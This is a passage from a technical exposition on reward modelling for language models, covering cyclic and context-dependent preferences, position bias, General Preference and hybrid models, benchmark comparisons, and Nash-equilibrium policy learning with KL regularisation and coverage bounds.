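Weighting changes the data for a score fit in the same way, but the fit only finds the scores closest to the new population's preferences. Fitting scores to each group separately avoids this problem if each group follows the Bradley-Terry model. The learner must then average the groups' probabilities, not their scores. Here the experts' score gap is ln 4 and the novices' is -ln 4, so averaging the gaps with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives a payoff of 0.39 instead of the correct 0.36.

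A correct average payoff may still be wrong for every judge. In the original population, the average of 0 is off by 0.6 for each judge, so the average squared error for an individual is 0.36, which equals τ. Repeated labels therefore show how much a system could gain by learning each user's preferences separately. To combine accuracy with efficient use of data, Shirali and colleagues recommend training separate reward models, although this requires more training and storage.

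### Features that matter only for some pairs

People may also use different criteria for different pairs. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, suppose that a judge looks only at the features that stand out in a pair. Write u_k(a) for the value of feature k in option a, and w_k for its weight. The preference probability is

P(a,b) = σ(sum over the salient k of w_k × (u_k(a) - u_k(b)))

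where σ is the logistic function. In their main version, the salient features are the t features on which the two options differ most. If every feature is salient in every pair, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

Cycles can arise even though the weights never change. Suppose judges compare three pairs of shoes and notice only the largest difference:

| | Value for money (weight 0.5) | Comfort (weight 0.4) | Looks (weight 0.3) | Weighted total |
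|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2.3 |
| **B** | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1.8 |
| **C** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.9 |

Between A and B, value for money differs most, so judges prefer A with probability σ(0.5 × 3) = 0.82. Between B and C they notice comfort and prefer B with probability 0.77. Between C and A they notice looks and prefer C with probability 0.71. If they considered all three features, they would rank the shoes A, C, B.

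These preferences still depend only on the pair, so the payoff guarantee holds if the class contains them. But the fitted payoff reproduces the cycle, so it is the wrong target for a developer who wants the ranking based on all features. Bower and Balzano estimate the weights by logistic regression, setting the differences in ignored features to zero. Their method requires knowing the rule that selects the salient features and having data in which every feature affects some comparisons. In their simulations, the error in the weights kept falling as they added data, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to the same features did not improve.

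The evidence from people is mixed. Bower and Balzano used 5,150 judgments of which of two US legislative districts has the more compact shape. In one triple, the first district beat the second every time and the second beat the third 67% of the time, but the first beat the third only 70% of the time. Of 48 triples, 17 violated strong stochastic transitivity and none violated the weak form, so there were no majority cycles. Their model agreed with people's full rankings better than an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit did on six of seven test sets, but it had no clear advantage on comparisons of shoes.

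AI judges may also give too much weight to features that stand out. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote answers that a judge had rejected to be more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing the facts. This flipped the judge's preference in about 35% of comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when the judge scored each answer separately. The result fits the idea that seeing two answers together draws attention to their differences, although the study didn't measure which features the judges used.

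### The order of the answers

If judges favour whichever answer comes first, the average label is no longer skew-symmetric. Suppose a's payoff against b would be 0.2 without this bias, and coming first adds 0.3. When a comes first, its average label is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. When b comes first, its average label is -0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1, but skew-symmetry would require -0.5.

Randomising the order solves this problem for a payoff fit. Scored for a, the average label is 0.5 when a comes first and -0.1 when it comes second, and the mean of the two is 0.2. If a always comes first, the learner estimates 0.5 however much data it has. Entering each comparison twice, as the least-squares procedure does, does not help, because the extra record only reverses a label that already contains the bias.

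If being shown first adds a constant c to the score gap, a score fit needs to estimate c along with the scores. Leaving c out causes a small error even when the order is random. For the scores in the report's first table and c = 1, the probabilities pooled over both orders are 0.756 for A over B and for B over C, and 0.916 for A over C. Scores fitted without c to match the 0.756 probabilities predict 0.905 for A over C.

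With an AI judge, the researcher can ask about every pair in both orders. Tripathi and colleagues combined the judge's probabilities from the two orders to correct for position bias. They left GPT models out of their experiments partly because these models had a strong position bias and did not provide the probabilities needed for this correction.

### Other options on offer

No function of pairs can fully describe preferences if a third option can change the choice between two others. Tripathi and colleagues asked Llama 3 judges to rank answers A and B together with either C or D. Replacing C with D reversed the order of A and B in 7.1% of cases for the 70-billion-parameter model and 10.5% for the 8-billion-parameter one. When C or D was listed first instead of last, the rates were 13.5% and 17.0%. Position therefore matters here too, and some reversals may come from general sensitivity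 to prompt wording.

People's choices can also change when they rank a longer list instead of comparing two options directly. In the district data, 20 pairs appeared in both formats, and the majority preference reversed for four of them. The sample is small, but the salient-feature model would predict such reversals if people consider more features when they rank a whole list.

This matters for datasets in which labelers rank several answers and every pair in the ranking becomes a comparison. Least squares then estimates each payoff averaged over the lists in the data, so the estimate depends on which lists were included, just as it depends on the mix of judges. A score fit has the same problem, and forcing the averages into scores can add further error.

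The learner could include the full list in x, but the number of payoffs grows quickly. With a hundred answers, each of the 4,950 pairs can appear with any of 98 third answers, which makes 485,100 payoffs for lists of three. It is usually easier to collect labels in the same format that the estimate will be used for. If a policy will be evaluated by comparing two answers at a time, the judges should see only two when they give their labels.

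## Choosing a function class that can represent cycles

A learner who expects cycles needs a function class that can represent them. A separate payoff for every pair would allow cycles, but language model data are too sparse for that, so a neural network has to compute the payoff from the text. The designs below differ in how much the form of the network restricts the payoffs it can represent. Each produces s(a,b), the log-odds that a is preferred to b. The payoff is 2σ(s) - 1, where σ is the logistic function, so a learner can fit any of them with logistic loss or least squares.

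### Reading both answers at once

The least restricted design, used in PairRM and PairPM, puts the prompt and both answers into one input and trains a language model to predict the winner. In a variant, Munos and colleagues prompted the model to pick the better of two summaries and took the log-odds from its output for one chosen token. Because the input contains both answers, the model can use details that matter only in comparison, as when two answers differ in a single date. A large enough network can represent any payoff table.

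The model has to run once for every pair of answers. Choosing among 500 answers takes 124,750 runs, compared with 500 for scoring each answer separately, and each pairwise run has to process two answers.

Swapping the order of the two answers can also change the verdict. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025, a different group from Zhang, Chen and Jiang) attribute this to the fact that language models process each word using only the words before it. Shuffling the order during training helps, but they report that the output stays highly asymmetric. Running the model on both orders and taking half the difference, as in the least-squares section, restores skew-symmetry exactly but doubles the number of runs from 124,750 to 249,500.

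### Giving each answer a vector

Zhang and colleagues propose a cheaper design, the General Preference Model. The network reads each answer separately, together with the prompt, and returns a short list of numbers, or vector. In the simplest version the vector has two entries, and

s(a,b) = a₁b₂ - a₂b₁

Swapping a and b flips the sign for any choice of vectors, so the function is always skew-symmetric. Comparing K answers takes K runs of the network, and the remaining arithmetic takes almost no compute.

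If both vectors have length 1, the formula gives the sine of the angle from a to b, measured anticlockwise. An answer therefore beats every answer within the next half-turn. Rock-paper-scissors needs three vectors 120 degrees apart:

| Answer | Angle | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0° | (1, 0) |
| **B** | 120° | (-0.5, 0.866) |
| **C** | 240° | (-0.5, -0.866) |

For A against B, the formula gives 1 × 0.866 - 0 × (-0.5) = 0.866. B against C and C against A give the same value, so each answer beats the next with probability σ(0.866) = 0.70.

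Unit vectors alone cannot produce the probability of 0.8 in the earlier table, because a sine never exceeds 1 and σ(1) is only 0.73. The General Preference Model keeps the vectors at length 1 for stable training, but multiplies the score by a positive factor that the network computes from the prompt. A factor of about 1.6 raises a score of 0.866 to ln 4, and σ(ln 4) = 0.8.

The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which each answer a has the vector (r(a), 1), since r(a) × 1 - 1 × r(b) is the difference between the scores of a and b. These vectors all point into the same half of the plane. When vectors do this, sorting the answers by angle gives a ranking, so a cycle is possible only if the vectors surround the origin.

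### What rank controls

A longer vector consists of several two-entry blocks, or planes, whose contributions add up. With k planes, the table of log-odds has rank at most 2k, where rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a combination of the others. Lee and Chen note that the rank of a skew-symmetric table is always even. Bradley-Terry and rock-paper-scissors tables both have rank 2, so rank measures how complex the preferences are rather than how cyclic they are.

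One plane can represent any table for three answers, but four answers may need two. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle and D beats all three. In one plane, D beats only the answers whose vectors lie in the half-turn after its own. The vectors for A, B and C cannot all lie there, because vectors that form a cycle surround the origin. With a second plane, A, B and C can keep their vectors in the first and share the vector (1, 0) in the second, while D has (0, 0) in the first and (0, -1) in the second. The second plane then adds nothing to the comparisons among A, B and C, and D beats each of them with log-odds of 1.

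Zhang and colleagues prove that enough planes can represent every skew-symmetric table. When the number of answers n is even, n/2 planes are enough. A table with k planes has k(2n - 2k - 1) free values. For a hundred answers, that is 197 with one plane, 764 with four and the full 4,950 with fifty. A learner who moves from 99 scores to four planes therefore has nearly eight times as many unknowns to estimate, and the error bounds grow with the size of the function class.

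Several models with other names belong to the same family. The blade-chest model, which Chen and Joachims introduced in 2016, gives each player an attack vector (the blade) and a defence vector (the chest). The log-odds that a beats b are the dot product of a's blade and b's chest, minus the dot product of b's blade and a's chest. If the blade and chest are single numbers, this is the two-entry formula above.

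Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, start from features φ that are already known for each answer and leave only the matrix between them to be learned:

s(a,b) = φ(a)ᵀ Θ φ(b)

Here Θ is skew-symmetric and has rank at most 2r. With ten features, Θ has 45 unknowns, or 17 if its rank is 2. If one feature is a constant, the class includes scores that are weighted sums of the other features. Lee and colleagues contrast this with models that need separate features for every pair, which language model developers rarely have.

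A straight line can also replace the logistic curve, so that P = 1/2 + s. The payoff is then 2s, and least squares becomes ordinary linear regression. The regressors are differences of products of the two answers' features, such as φ₁(a)φ₂(b) - φ₂(a)φ₁(b), so standard software finds the best fit when the rank is unrestricted. But the learner has to keep s between -1/2 and 1/2, or the model will predict probabilities below 0 or above 1.

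### Limiting complexity without choosing a rank

For a fixed list of options with many comparisons, such as players in a league, a learner can estimate the table of log-odds directly. Fang and colleagues list such methods among the remedies for the limits of the Bradley-Terry model. Restricting the table's rank is difficult because the best table of a given rank is hard to compute, and many weak influences may matter alongside a few strong ones.

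Lee and Chen instead restrict the nuclear norm, which adds up the strengths of the patterns in the table rather than counting them as the rank does. This makes the fitting problem convex and lets the learner tune complexity smoothly instead of jumping from rank 2 to rank 4.

If there are m options and each pair enters the data with probability p, the squared error in the probabilities is at most a constant times C/√(pm), where C is the nuclear-norm limit divided by m. If no log-odds exceed B in absolute value, a table with k planes satisfies the limit with C = B√(2k). Going from one plane to four doubles the error bound, and offsetting that takes four times as many comparisons. The method gives no estimate for options outside the list, so it suits leaderboards better than reward models.

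### A score plus a cyclic part

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, give the ranking its own term. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model is

s(a,b) = r(a) - r(b) + (a term of the General Preference Model)

With k planes, the network returns 2k + 1 numbers for each answer. It still runs only once per answer and has skew-symmetry built in.

Huang and colleagues argue that for any fixed number of planes, there is a cycle whose members cannot all be beaten by another answer. This is correct if the model must match the log-odds in the cycle exactly. In rock-paper-scissors, the three vectors add up to zero, so the log-odds of any fourth answer against them also add up to zero, and it cannot beat all three. Larger cycles can have the same effect when there are more planes. But adding one plane always makes it possible for an answer to beat the whole cycle, and the hybrid's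 score is in effect an extra plane in which one coordinate is constant. Apart from the limit on vector lengths, a slightly larger General Preference Model can therefore represent everything the hybrid can, though the hybrid may be easier to train.

The model also separates ranking from cycles less cleanly than its name suggests. The second term is purely cyclic only if the answers' vectors average to zero. In one trained model, the average was about (0.13, -0.51), which is far from zero for vectors of length 1, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may carry some of the ranking. Applying the Hodge decomposition to the model's total log-odds over a sample of answers is a better way to measure how cyclic the fitted preferences are.

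Okahara and colleagues build this separation into the model by constraining the score part and the cyclic part to be orthogonal for a fixed list of options. They then give the cyclic part a prior that pulls small terms towards zero and barely changes large ones. If the data contain little evidence of cycles, the fit stays close to a Bradley-Terry model, so no one has to choose between a model with cycles and one without.

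The table compares the designs. The counts are for a fixed list of a hundred answers and vectors of any length:

| Class | Free values | Network runs for K answers | Built-in skew-symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint pair model | 9,900, or 4,950 after averaging both orders | K(K - 1)/2, or K(K - 1) for both orders | Only after averaging |
| Vectors, four planes | 764 | K | Yes |
| Score plus one plane | 294 | K | Yes |
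| Vectors, one plane | 197 | K | Yes |
| Scores | 99 | K | Yes |

### Results on constructed cycles

Zhang and colleagues built cyclic data from UltraFeedback, where each answer has separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They picked three answers to a prompt and decided each pair by a different criterion, so that the preferences formed a cycle. On four such datasets of 216 to 363 examples, the General Preference Model predicted every preference correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model was right 50% to 63% of the time.

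A Bradley-Terry model gives each option a single score, so it can correctly predict at most two thirds of the preferences in a three-way cycle. Three of the four Bradley-Terry models came close to that limit, though the researchers describe the result as random guessing. The experiment confirms that the vectors can represent cycles and that ordinary training finds vectors that do. It doesn't show how often judges have cyclic preferences, because the researchers chose the criterion for each pair.

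Huang and colleagues added a fourth answer that beats the other three. Accuracy rose from 50% to 75%, then towards 100%. The 75% level is consistent with a model that has learned the three comparisons with the dominant answer but is still at chance on the remaining three. The hybrid finished the first stage sooner than a General Preference Model with two planes and ended with higher accuracy. A General Preference Model with one plane never learned the cycle, as expected from the geometry.

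### Results on benchmarks

Both groups trained models on about 80,000 public comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a model prefers the better of two answers. Huang and colleagues also used RewardBench 2, where the model has to pick the best of four. The table gives the best average for each type of model, in percent:

| Benchmark and base model | Trained by | Scores | General Preference Model | Hybrid |
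|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B | Zhang and colleagues | 74.9 | 82.3 | |
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B | Huang and colleagues | 79.8 | 81.0 | 82.2 |
| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B | Zhang and colleagues | 90.6 | 91.9 | |
| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B | Huang and colleagues | 90.5 | 91.1 | 92.0 |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma-2B | Huang and colleagues | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| RewardBench 2, Llama-3.1-8B | Huang and colleagues | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

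The largest gain that Zhang and colleagues report, 7.4 points for Gemma-2B, shrinks to 1.2 points when Huang and colleagues train the same kinds of model, mostly because their Bradley-Terry baseline is better. One possible reason is a temperature setting, a constant that sharpens the predictions during training. Huang and colleagues applied it to every model, while Zhang and colleagues list it only for their own model.

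The remaining gains are small compared with the noise. RewardBench 2 has about 1,900 prompts spread unevenly over six domains, so a single average for Gemma-2B has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points. The standard error of the difference between two models tested on the same prompts is somewhat smaller. Huang and colleagues stress the hybrid's lead in the Ties domain, where several answers are equally correct. For Llama-3.1-8B, that lead is 74.5% to 73.5%, a difference of one prompt out of 102. Removing parts of the hybrid changed its average by between −1.1 and +0.6 points, so minor design choices matter about as much as the cyclic part.

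Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B for three rounds, using either the General Preference Model or Bradley-Terry scores, with two algorithms that reward answers for beating the policy's own current answers. They measured win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. In all 12 matched comparisons, the policy trained with the General Preference Model had the higher raw win rate, by 0.7 to 4.9 points. But these policies also wrote longer answers, in one case averaging 3,249 tokens instead of 1,969. After correction for length, they were ahead in only two of the 12 comparisons.

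The hybrid did better on the corrected measure. With a preference model based on Gemma-2B, the final win rates were 40.1% for scores, 40.3% for the General Preference Model and 43.0% for the hybrid. With one based on Llama-3.1-8B, they were 40.6%, 41.1% and 40.6%.

Huang and colleagues got their best policies by giving the hybrid's score part more weight than its cyclic part and changing the weights between rounds, which raised the hybrid's figures to 44.8% and 41.9%. In round t, the score part has weight 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part 1 - 1/√t, so the cyclic part has no weight in the first round and 0.42 in the third, when the score part has 1.58. In a test with the Llama-based model, reversing the schedule to favour the cyclic part lowered the win rate to 38.7%.

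### Cycles or capacity?

RewardBench does not test whether a model can represent cycles. Each prompt has a better answer and a worse one, so a score that always ranked the better answer first would reach 100%. The same is true for prompts with one correct answer and three wrong ones. Cycles in the training data could still matter indirectly, by distorting the fitted scores, but the gains may equally come from the larger output layer, the factor that depends on the prompt or the limit on vector lengths. In the table, the lead over scores is always smaller for the larger base model, as we would expect if the extra structure mainly helps a weak network.

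Evidence from fixed lists of players is stronger. When each player has a separately fitted score, a larger network cannot improve the scores, so better predictions on new matches must come from a different curve for converting score differences into win probabilities, or from preferences that scores cannot represent. Lee and Chen report better predictions than the Bradley-Terry model for StarCraft II and similar predictions for tennis, where players can mostly be ranked.

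For language models, a simple control is to remove the cyclic part of the general model's log-odds after training, using the Hodge decomposition, and test the remaining score part on the same pairs. If accuracy hardly changes, the general model's advantage over Bradley-Terry did not come from cycles. The published comparisons of the two models do not include this control.

A second test uses triples in which a different judge labels each pair. When the three labels form a cycle, it can run in either direction, A over B over C over A or the reverse. The ratio of the two probabilities is

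exp(s(A,B) + s(B,C) + s(C,A))

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds around a triple sum to zero, so a cycle is equally likely to run in either direction, whatever the scores are. A general model predicts the direction from the sign of its own sum. If scores govern the preferences, about half of the cyclic triples will run in the predicted direction, and extra capacity cannot change that. In rock-paper-scissors, if each winning move is preferred with probability 0.8, 98% of cyclic triples run in the same direction.

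The test also detects milder failures. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.85, 13% of triples form a cycle by chance, and in 74% of those A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A model that always predicts this direction would need about 18 cyclic triples to reach two standard errors above one half, which takes roughly 420 labels. These preferences contain no majority cycle, so a positive result rejects the Bradley-Terry model but does not rule out a ranking.

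### A selection procedure

The choice between scores and a more general class is an ordinary problem of model selection, provided that the held-out data contain closed triples. One workable procedure has five steps:

1. Collect several answers for a sample of prompts and label every pair among them, with the order of the answers randomised. Hold out whole prompts, so that no answer appears in both training and test data.
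2. Train a score model and a score plus one plane on the same data, with the same base model, loss and temperature. Give both the same amount of tuning, and repeat each run with several random seeds.
3. Compare the average logistic loss on held-out pairs. Calculate the difference label by label, average it within each prompt, and take the standard error over prompts.
4. Add up the loss over the three labels of each held-out triple and compare the models again. Then check whether the cyclic triples run in the direction that the general model predicts.
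5. Keep the scores unless the general model wins by more than two standard errors on both pairs and triples, and the result holds across seeds.

Suppose the general model's average loss is 0.004 lower than the score-based model's on 2,000 held-out pairs, each from its own prompt, and the per-pair differences in loss have a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error is 0.10/√2,000 = 0.0022, so the gap is 1.8 standard errors and the learner keeps the score-based model.

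The more accuracy a model loses by using scores, the fewer held-out labels are needed to detect the loss. In rock-paper-scissors, where the best scores lose 0.193 per label, 33 held-out labels would be enough for the loss to reach two standard errors if both models were fitted perfectly. Detecting the loss that Xing measured in Chatbot Arena votes, about 0.0009 on the same scale, would take around 9,000. A loss that small rarely justifies a more complex model.

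If the general model predicts pairs better but the cyclic triples run in both directions equally often, its advantage probably comes from its capacity, and the next step is to try a larger score network. If the triples run in the predicted direction, the learner can add planes one at a time as long as each one lowers the held-out loss by more than the noise.

A joint pair model is worth training when it still predicts held-out triples better than the vectors do and there are few answers to compare. A developer can also combine the designs, using scores to cut 500 answers to the best 10 and then a joint model to compare the 45 remaining pairs in both orders. This takes 590 runs instead of 249,500. It works as long as the cycles are among the top answers and the scores do not eliminate any answer in those cycles.

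## From an estimated payoff function to a policy

A learner with scores can train a policy to favour the answers that score highest. A payoff function gives no such ranking, and if preferences form a cycle, there may be no best answer. In the rock-paper-scissors table, every answer loses to another, so a policy that always gives the same answer can have a payoff as low as -0.6. Picking one of the three answers at random does better, because it wins, ties and loses equally often against A, B or C. Its average payoff is therefore 0, whichever answers the opponent gives, so no opponent can beat it on average.

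This mix is the Nash equilibrium of the preference game, in which two players each choose a policy, a judge compares an answer from each, and one player's payoff is the other's loss. Munos and colleagues proposed this equilibrium as the target for training language models. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that any finite payoff table has such an equilibrium. Because the players have the same options, an equilibrium policy has a payoff of at least 0 against every opponent, so judges prefer its answers at least half the time.

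If one answer beats all the others, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer. In the earlier population where 55% of people rank the answers A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A, the equilibrium is A, although a Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first. Adding copies of C does not change the equilibrium, because A beats the copies too.

When three answers form a cycle, the equilibrium gives each one a probability proportional to the payoff between the other two. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) works this out for Condorcet's three groups of voters. Suppose 45% of people rank the answers A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A and 25% rank them C, A, B. The payoffs are 0.4 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and 0.1 for C over A, so the equilibrium gives A with probability 0.5, B with 0.1 and C with 0.4. B is rare because it is mainly useful for beating C,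 which beats A only narrowly, and because it loses to A by a larger margin.

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium also responds more smoothly to changes in the population. If the three groups make up 34%, 33% and 33% of people, a Bradley-Terry fit with equal sampling ranks A first, so a policy that maximises the score always gives A. Moving one percentage point from the first group to the second makes that policy always give B. The same change moves each equilibrium probability by at most 0.02.

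### Adding a pull towards the reference policy

An estimated payoff is most reliable for answers like those in the data, which often come from the reference policy π₀. Developers therefore penalise both players for moving away from it. If the players use policies π and π′, the KL-regularised payoff for the first player is

J(π,π′) = average of g(x,a,b) - KL(π‖π₀)/η + KL(π′‖π₀)/η

where a comes from π and b from π′. The opponent's penalty has a plus sign because it counts in the first player's favour. This game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy:

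π*(a) is proportional to π₀(a) × exp(η × average payoff of a against π*)

The formula omits the prompt for brevity. The score-based solution from the earlier section has the same softmax form, with the score in place of the average payoff. But here π* appears on both sides of the equation, so the learner must find a policy that is the best response to itself.

In rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference policy, the uniform policy is the equilibrium for every η. Every answer has an average payoff of 0 against it, so the exponential is 1 for all three and the formula returns the uniform policy. If the reference policy instead gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the equilibrium is about 0.48, 0.22 and 0.29 when η is 1. When η is 10, it is about 0.35, 0.29 and 0.36, much closer to the uniform equilibrium of the game without a penalty.

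A strong penalty weakens the policy even when there is no cycle. Suppose A and B are the only two answers, A beats B with probability 0.8, and the reference policy is uniform. With η at 1, the equilibrium policy gives A with probability 0.65, and an opponent that ignores the penalty can get a payoff of 0.21 by always giving A. With the weaker penalty at η = 10, the equilibrium policy gives A with probability 0.998.

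The duality gap of a pair of policies is the sum of what each player could gain in the regularised game by switching to a best response to the other's policy. The guarantees below bound this gap or one player's part of it, so they compare the learned policy with what is achievable under the penalty, not with the unpenalised equilibrium.

### Least squares, then the equilibrium

In *Beyond Pessimism*, from April 2026, Zhang and colleagues analyse the most direct procedure:

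1. Estimate the payoff function by least squares from a fixed set of comparisons.
2. Compute the equilibrium of the regularised game as if the estimate were the truth.

The second step looks risky. Optimising against an estimate tends to favour answers whose payoffs are overestimated, and the learner cannot collect new comparisons to correct the mistake. Earlier methods lowered the estimated payoff wherever data were scarce. Zhang and colleagues prove that no such correction is needed. If the function class contains the true payoff, then with probability at least 1 - δ the duality gap is at most a constant times

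(η + η³) × C × log(|G|/δ) / n

where n is the number of comparisons and C measures coverage, defined below. The payoffs may contain any number of cycles.

### Why the error enters squared

The proof has four steps, which are simpler for a preference game than for the general two-player games that Zhang and colleagues consider, because both players share one equilibrium policy. For a fixed prompt, π̂ is the learned policy, π* is the true equilibrium, ĝ is the estimated payoff and e = ĝ - g* is its error.

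**The loss from a suboptimal policy is a KL divergence.** Fix the opponent, and let f(a) be the average payoff of a against it. The best response is β(a) = π₀(a) × exp(η × f(a))/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can solve this for f(a) and substitute the result into the regularised payoff of any policy π. Apart from the opponent's penalty, which is fixed, that payoff becomes

(log Z - KL(π‖β)) / η

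It is largest when π equals β, and any other policy loses exactly KL(π‖β)/η.

**Small changes in payoffs change a softmax policy only slightly.** If the exponents of two softmax policies differ by at most Δ for every answer, the KL divergence between them is at most Δ²/2. If a player responds to average payoffs that are wrong by up to 0.05, the exponents are wrong by up to 0.05η, and the player loses at most η × 0.05²/2, or 0.00125 when η is 1. The loss depends on the square of the error because the penalty makes the optimum smooth, so small moves away from it lower the player's objective very little. Without the penalty, a tiny error can switch the best response from one answer to another.

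**Skew-symmetry removes the troublesome error.** The learned policy satisfies the softmax formula with ĝ, and the true equilibrium satisfies it with g*. Take logarithms of both formulas, subtract one from the other, multiply by v(a) = π̂(a) - π*(a) and add up over all answers. The normalising constants disappear because v adds up to zero. The left side becomes KL(π̂‖π*) + KL(π*‖π̂), which is at least d², where d is the sum of the absolute values of v. Replacing ĝ by g* + e and π̂ by π* + v on the right gives

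d² ≤ η × sum over a and b of v(a) × [g*(a,b)v(b) + e(a,b)v(b) + e(a,b)π*(b)]

The first two terms add up to zero. Swapping a and b leaves v(a)v(b) unchanged but flips the sign of g* and e, so the contributions of each pair cancel. The second term contains the estimate's error on pairs of answers that the learned policy may wrongly favour, and bounding it directly would have required data on those pairs.

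Only the third term remains. It contains errors against the true equilibrium policy, π*. Let E be the largest error in any answer's estimated average payoff against π*. The third term is at most η × d × E, so d ≤ ηE. If η is 1 and E is 0.05, the learned policy assigns at most 2.5 percentage points of probability to the wrong answers.

**The gap is at most a multiple of E².** An opponent's best gain against π̂ is the gain from playing π* plus the further gain from switching to the best response to π̂. By the first step, both gains are KL divergences divided by η. The exponents differ by at most η(d + E) in the first and ηd in the second, so the total gain is at most η(d + E)²/2 + ηd²/2. Since d ≤ ηE, this is at most E² times a constant that depends only on η.

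For general two-player games, Zhang and colleagues bound one side of the gap by

(2η + 10η³) × average of E² over prompts

If η is 1 and E is 0.05 for every prompt, this is 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03. No opponent can then gain more than 0.03 against the learned policy, which corresponds to 1.5 percentage points of win rate if the penalties are equal. (Keeping the smaller constants of the preference game gives a factor of 2.5 instead of 12, and a bound of about 0.006.)

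### One-sided coverage

The last step is to bound E² by the average squared error over the data, which is at most 16 × log(|G|/δ)/n, as shown in the least-squares section. The ratio described there bounds how much larger the squared error on one pair can be than the average. C is the largest average this ratio can have when one answer comes from the equilibrium policy and the other from any policy. The average of E² is then at most C times the average squared error.

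The data must therefore cover the equilibrium policy against itself and against every one-sided deviation from it. Comparing only the equilibrium's own answers is not enough, because an answer that judges never saw might beat them all. But the data need not cover pairs in which both answers are unlikely at equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that this one-sided coverage is necessary for learning equilibria from fixed data.

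Suppose there are a hundred answers to one prompt, the equilibrium gives three of them 99% of the probability, and the class allows any payoff for each pair. If judges compare all 4,950 pairs equally often, C is about 4,950. Only 294 pairs include at least one of those three answers. Assigning 70% of the comparisons to those pairs and spreading the rest over the others lowers C to about 570. The learner can't skip the other pairs in such an unrestricted class, because the penalty keeps the probability of every answer in the reference policy above zero.

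In a class with few weights, C can be much smaller. Suppose C = 5 and η = 1, with a million functions and a 5% chance of failure as in the earlier example. After that example's 10,000 comparisons, the bound on one side of the gap is 1.6, which is too large to be useful for payoffs between -1 and 1. It falls to 0.03 after about 540,000 comparisons.

The learner also cannot know C in advance. Chen and Zhang point out that checking whether the data suffice to find the equilibrium requires knowing the equilibrium. They instead require coverage of the reference policy and all one-sided deviations from it, and the learner can estimate this coverage before training. Their bound still shrinks like 1/n, but for two players it contains a factor of exp(4η) on the payoff scale, which is about 55 when η is 1.

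### Reaching the equilibrium by self-play

Computing the equilibrium exactly is impractical for a language model, so Zhang and colleagues also analyse self-play. Both players start at the reference policy. In each round, every answer's new probability is proportional to

π(a)^(1 - α/η) × π₀(a)^(α/η) × exp(α × average estimated payoff of a)

where π is the player's current policy and the average is over the opponent's current answers. The step size α starts at η and shrinks over time, as 2η/(t + 2) in round t. The first two factors pull the policy back towards the reference, and the third shifts it towards answers that currently win.

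After T rounds, the final policies have a duality gap at most 24η/√(T + 1) larger than that of the exact procedure. If η is 1, the bound guarantees a difference of at most 0.03 after about 640,000 rounds, though far fewer may be enough in practice. The guarantee covers the last policy, whereas many older methods guarantee only that the average of all past policies approaches equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the individual policies those methods produce can circle the equilibrium without settling. Munos and colleagues note that storing and sampling from a mixture of past policies would take a lot of memory and computation for language models.

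*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) extends both the 1/n rate and the guarantee for the last policy to games with several steps.

### What pessimism offers

The older approach, called pessimism, assumes the worst about anything the data leave uncertain. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) first fit a preference function by maximum likelihood. They keep every function in the class whose predictions on the data are close to those of the fitted function. They judge each policy by how well it does against the strongest opponent under the least favourable of these functions, and choose the policy that does best.

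On the payoff scale, their bound on one side of the gap is

8 × √(2 × C × log(|G|/δ) / n)

This bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. With 540,000 comparisons and C = 5, it is about 0.14, compared with 0.03 for plain least squares when η is 1. Their coverage measure is somewhat less demanding than that of Zhang and colleagues, so using the same C for both favours the newer bound.

But the pessimistic bound does not depend on η, whereas the newer one grows with η³. In this example, the pessimistic bound is smaller once η exceeds about 1.7. At η = 10, the factor of 12 in the newer bound becomes 10,020. A developer who wants a policy close to the unpenalised equilibrium therefore cannot conclude from the 1/n rate that pessimism is unnecessary.

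Ye and colleagues themselves doubt that real datasets have good enough coverage for such bounds. They cite a training run in which the new policy made its answers, on average, more than exp(25) times as likely as the reference policy did. In a regularised preference game, this ratio cannot exceed exp(2η), so a ratio of exp(25) would require an η of at least 12.5. At η = 12.5, the factor in the newer bound would be almost 20,000.

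*Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, by Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), helps explain where the faster rate comes from. They measure the gap without a KL penalty and allow an arbitrary error in the preference model. Their algorithms have a gap proportional to the model's error times its coverage, and they prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. An error that shrinks like 1/√n therefore gives a gap that shrinks like 1/√n. The 1/n rate depends on a regularised target, for which small errors in the policy add little to the gap.

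### What coverage of the reference policy costs

Wu and colleagues also get a 1/n rate without pessimism, using maximum likelihood instead of least squares. Their data only need to cover pairs of answers from the reference policy. The penalty keeps every possible solution within a fixed factor of that policy, so data that cover the reference policy also cover the solution. However, this factor is exponential in η and appears several times in the bound.

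They use P as the payoff instead of g, so an η of 1 on their scale is 1/2 here. At that value, the number of comparisons they require for a gap of ε, also measured in P, is about

95,000 × C × log(|G|/δ) / ε

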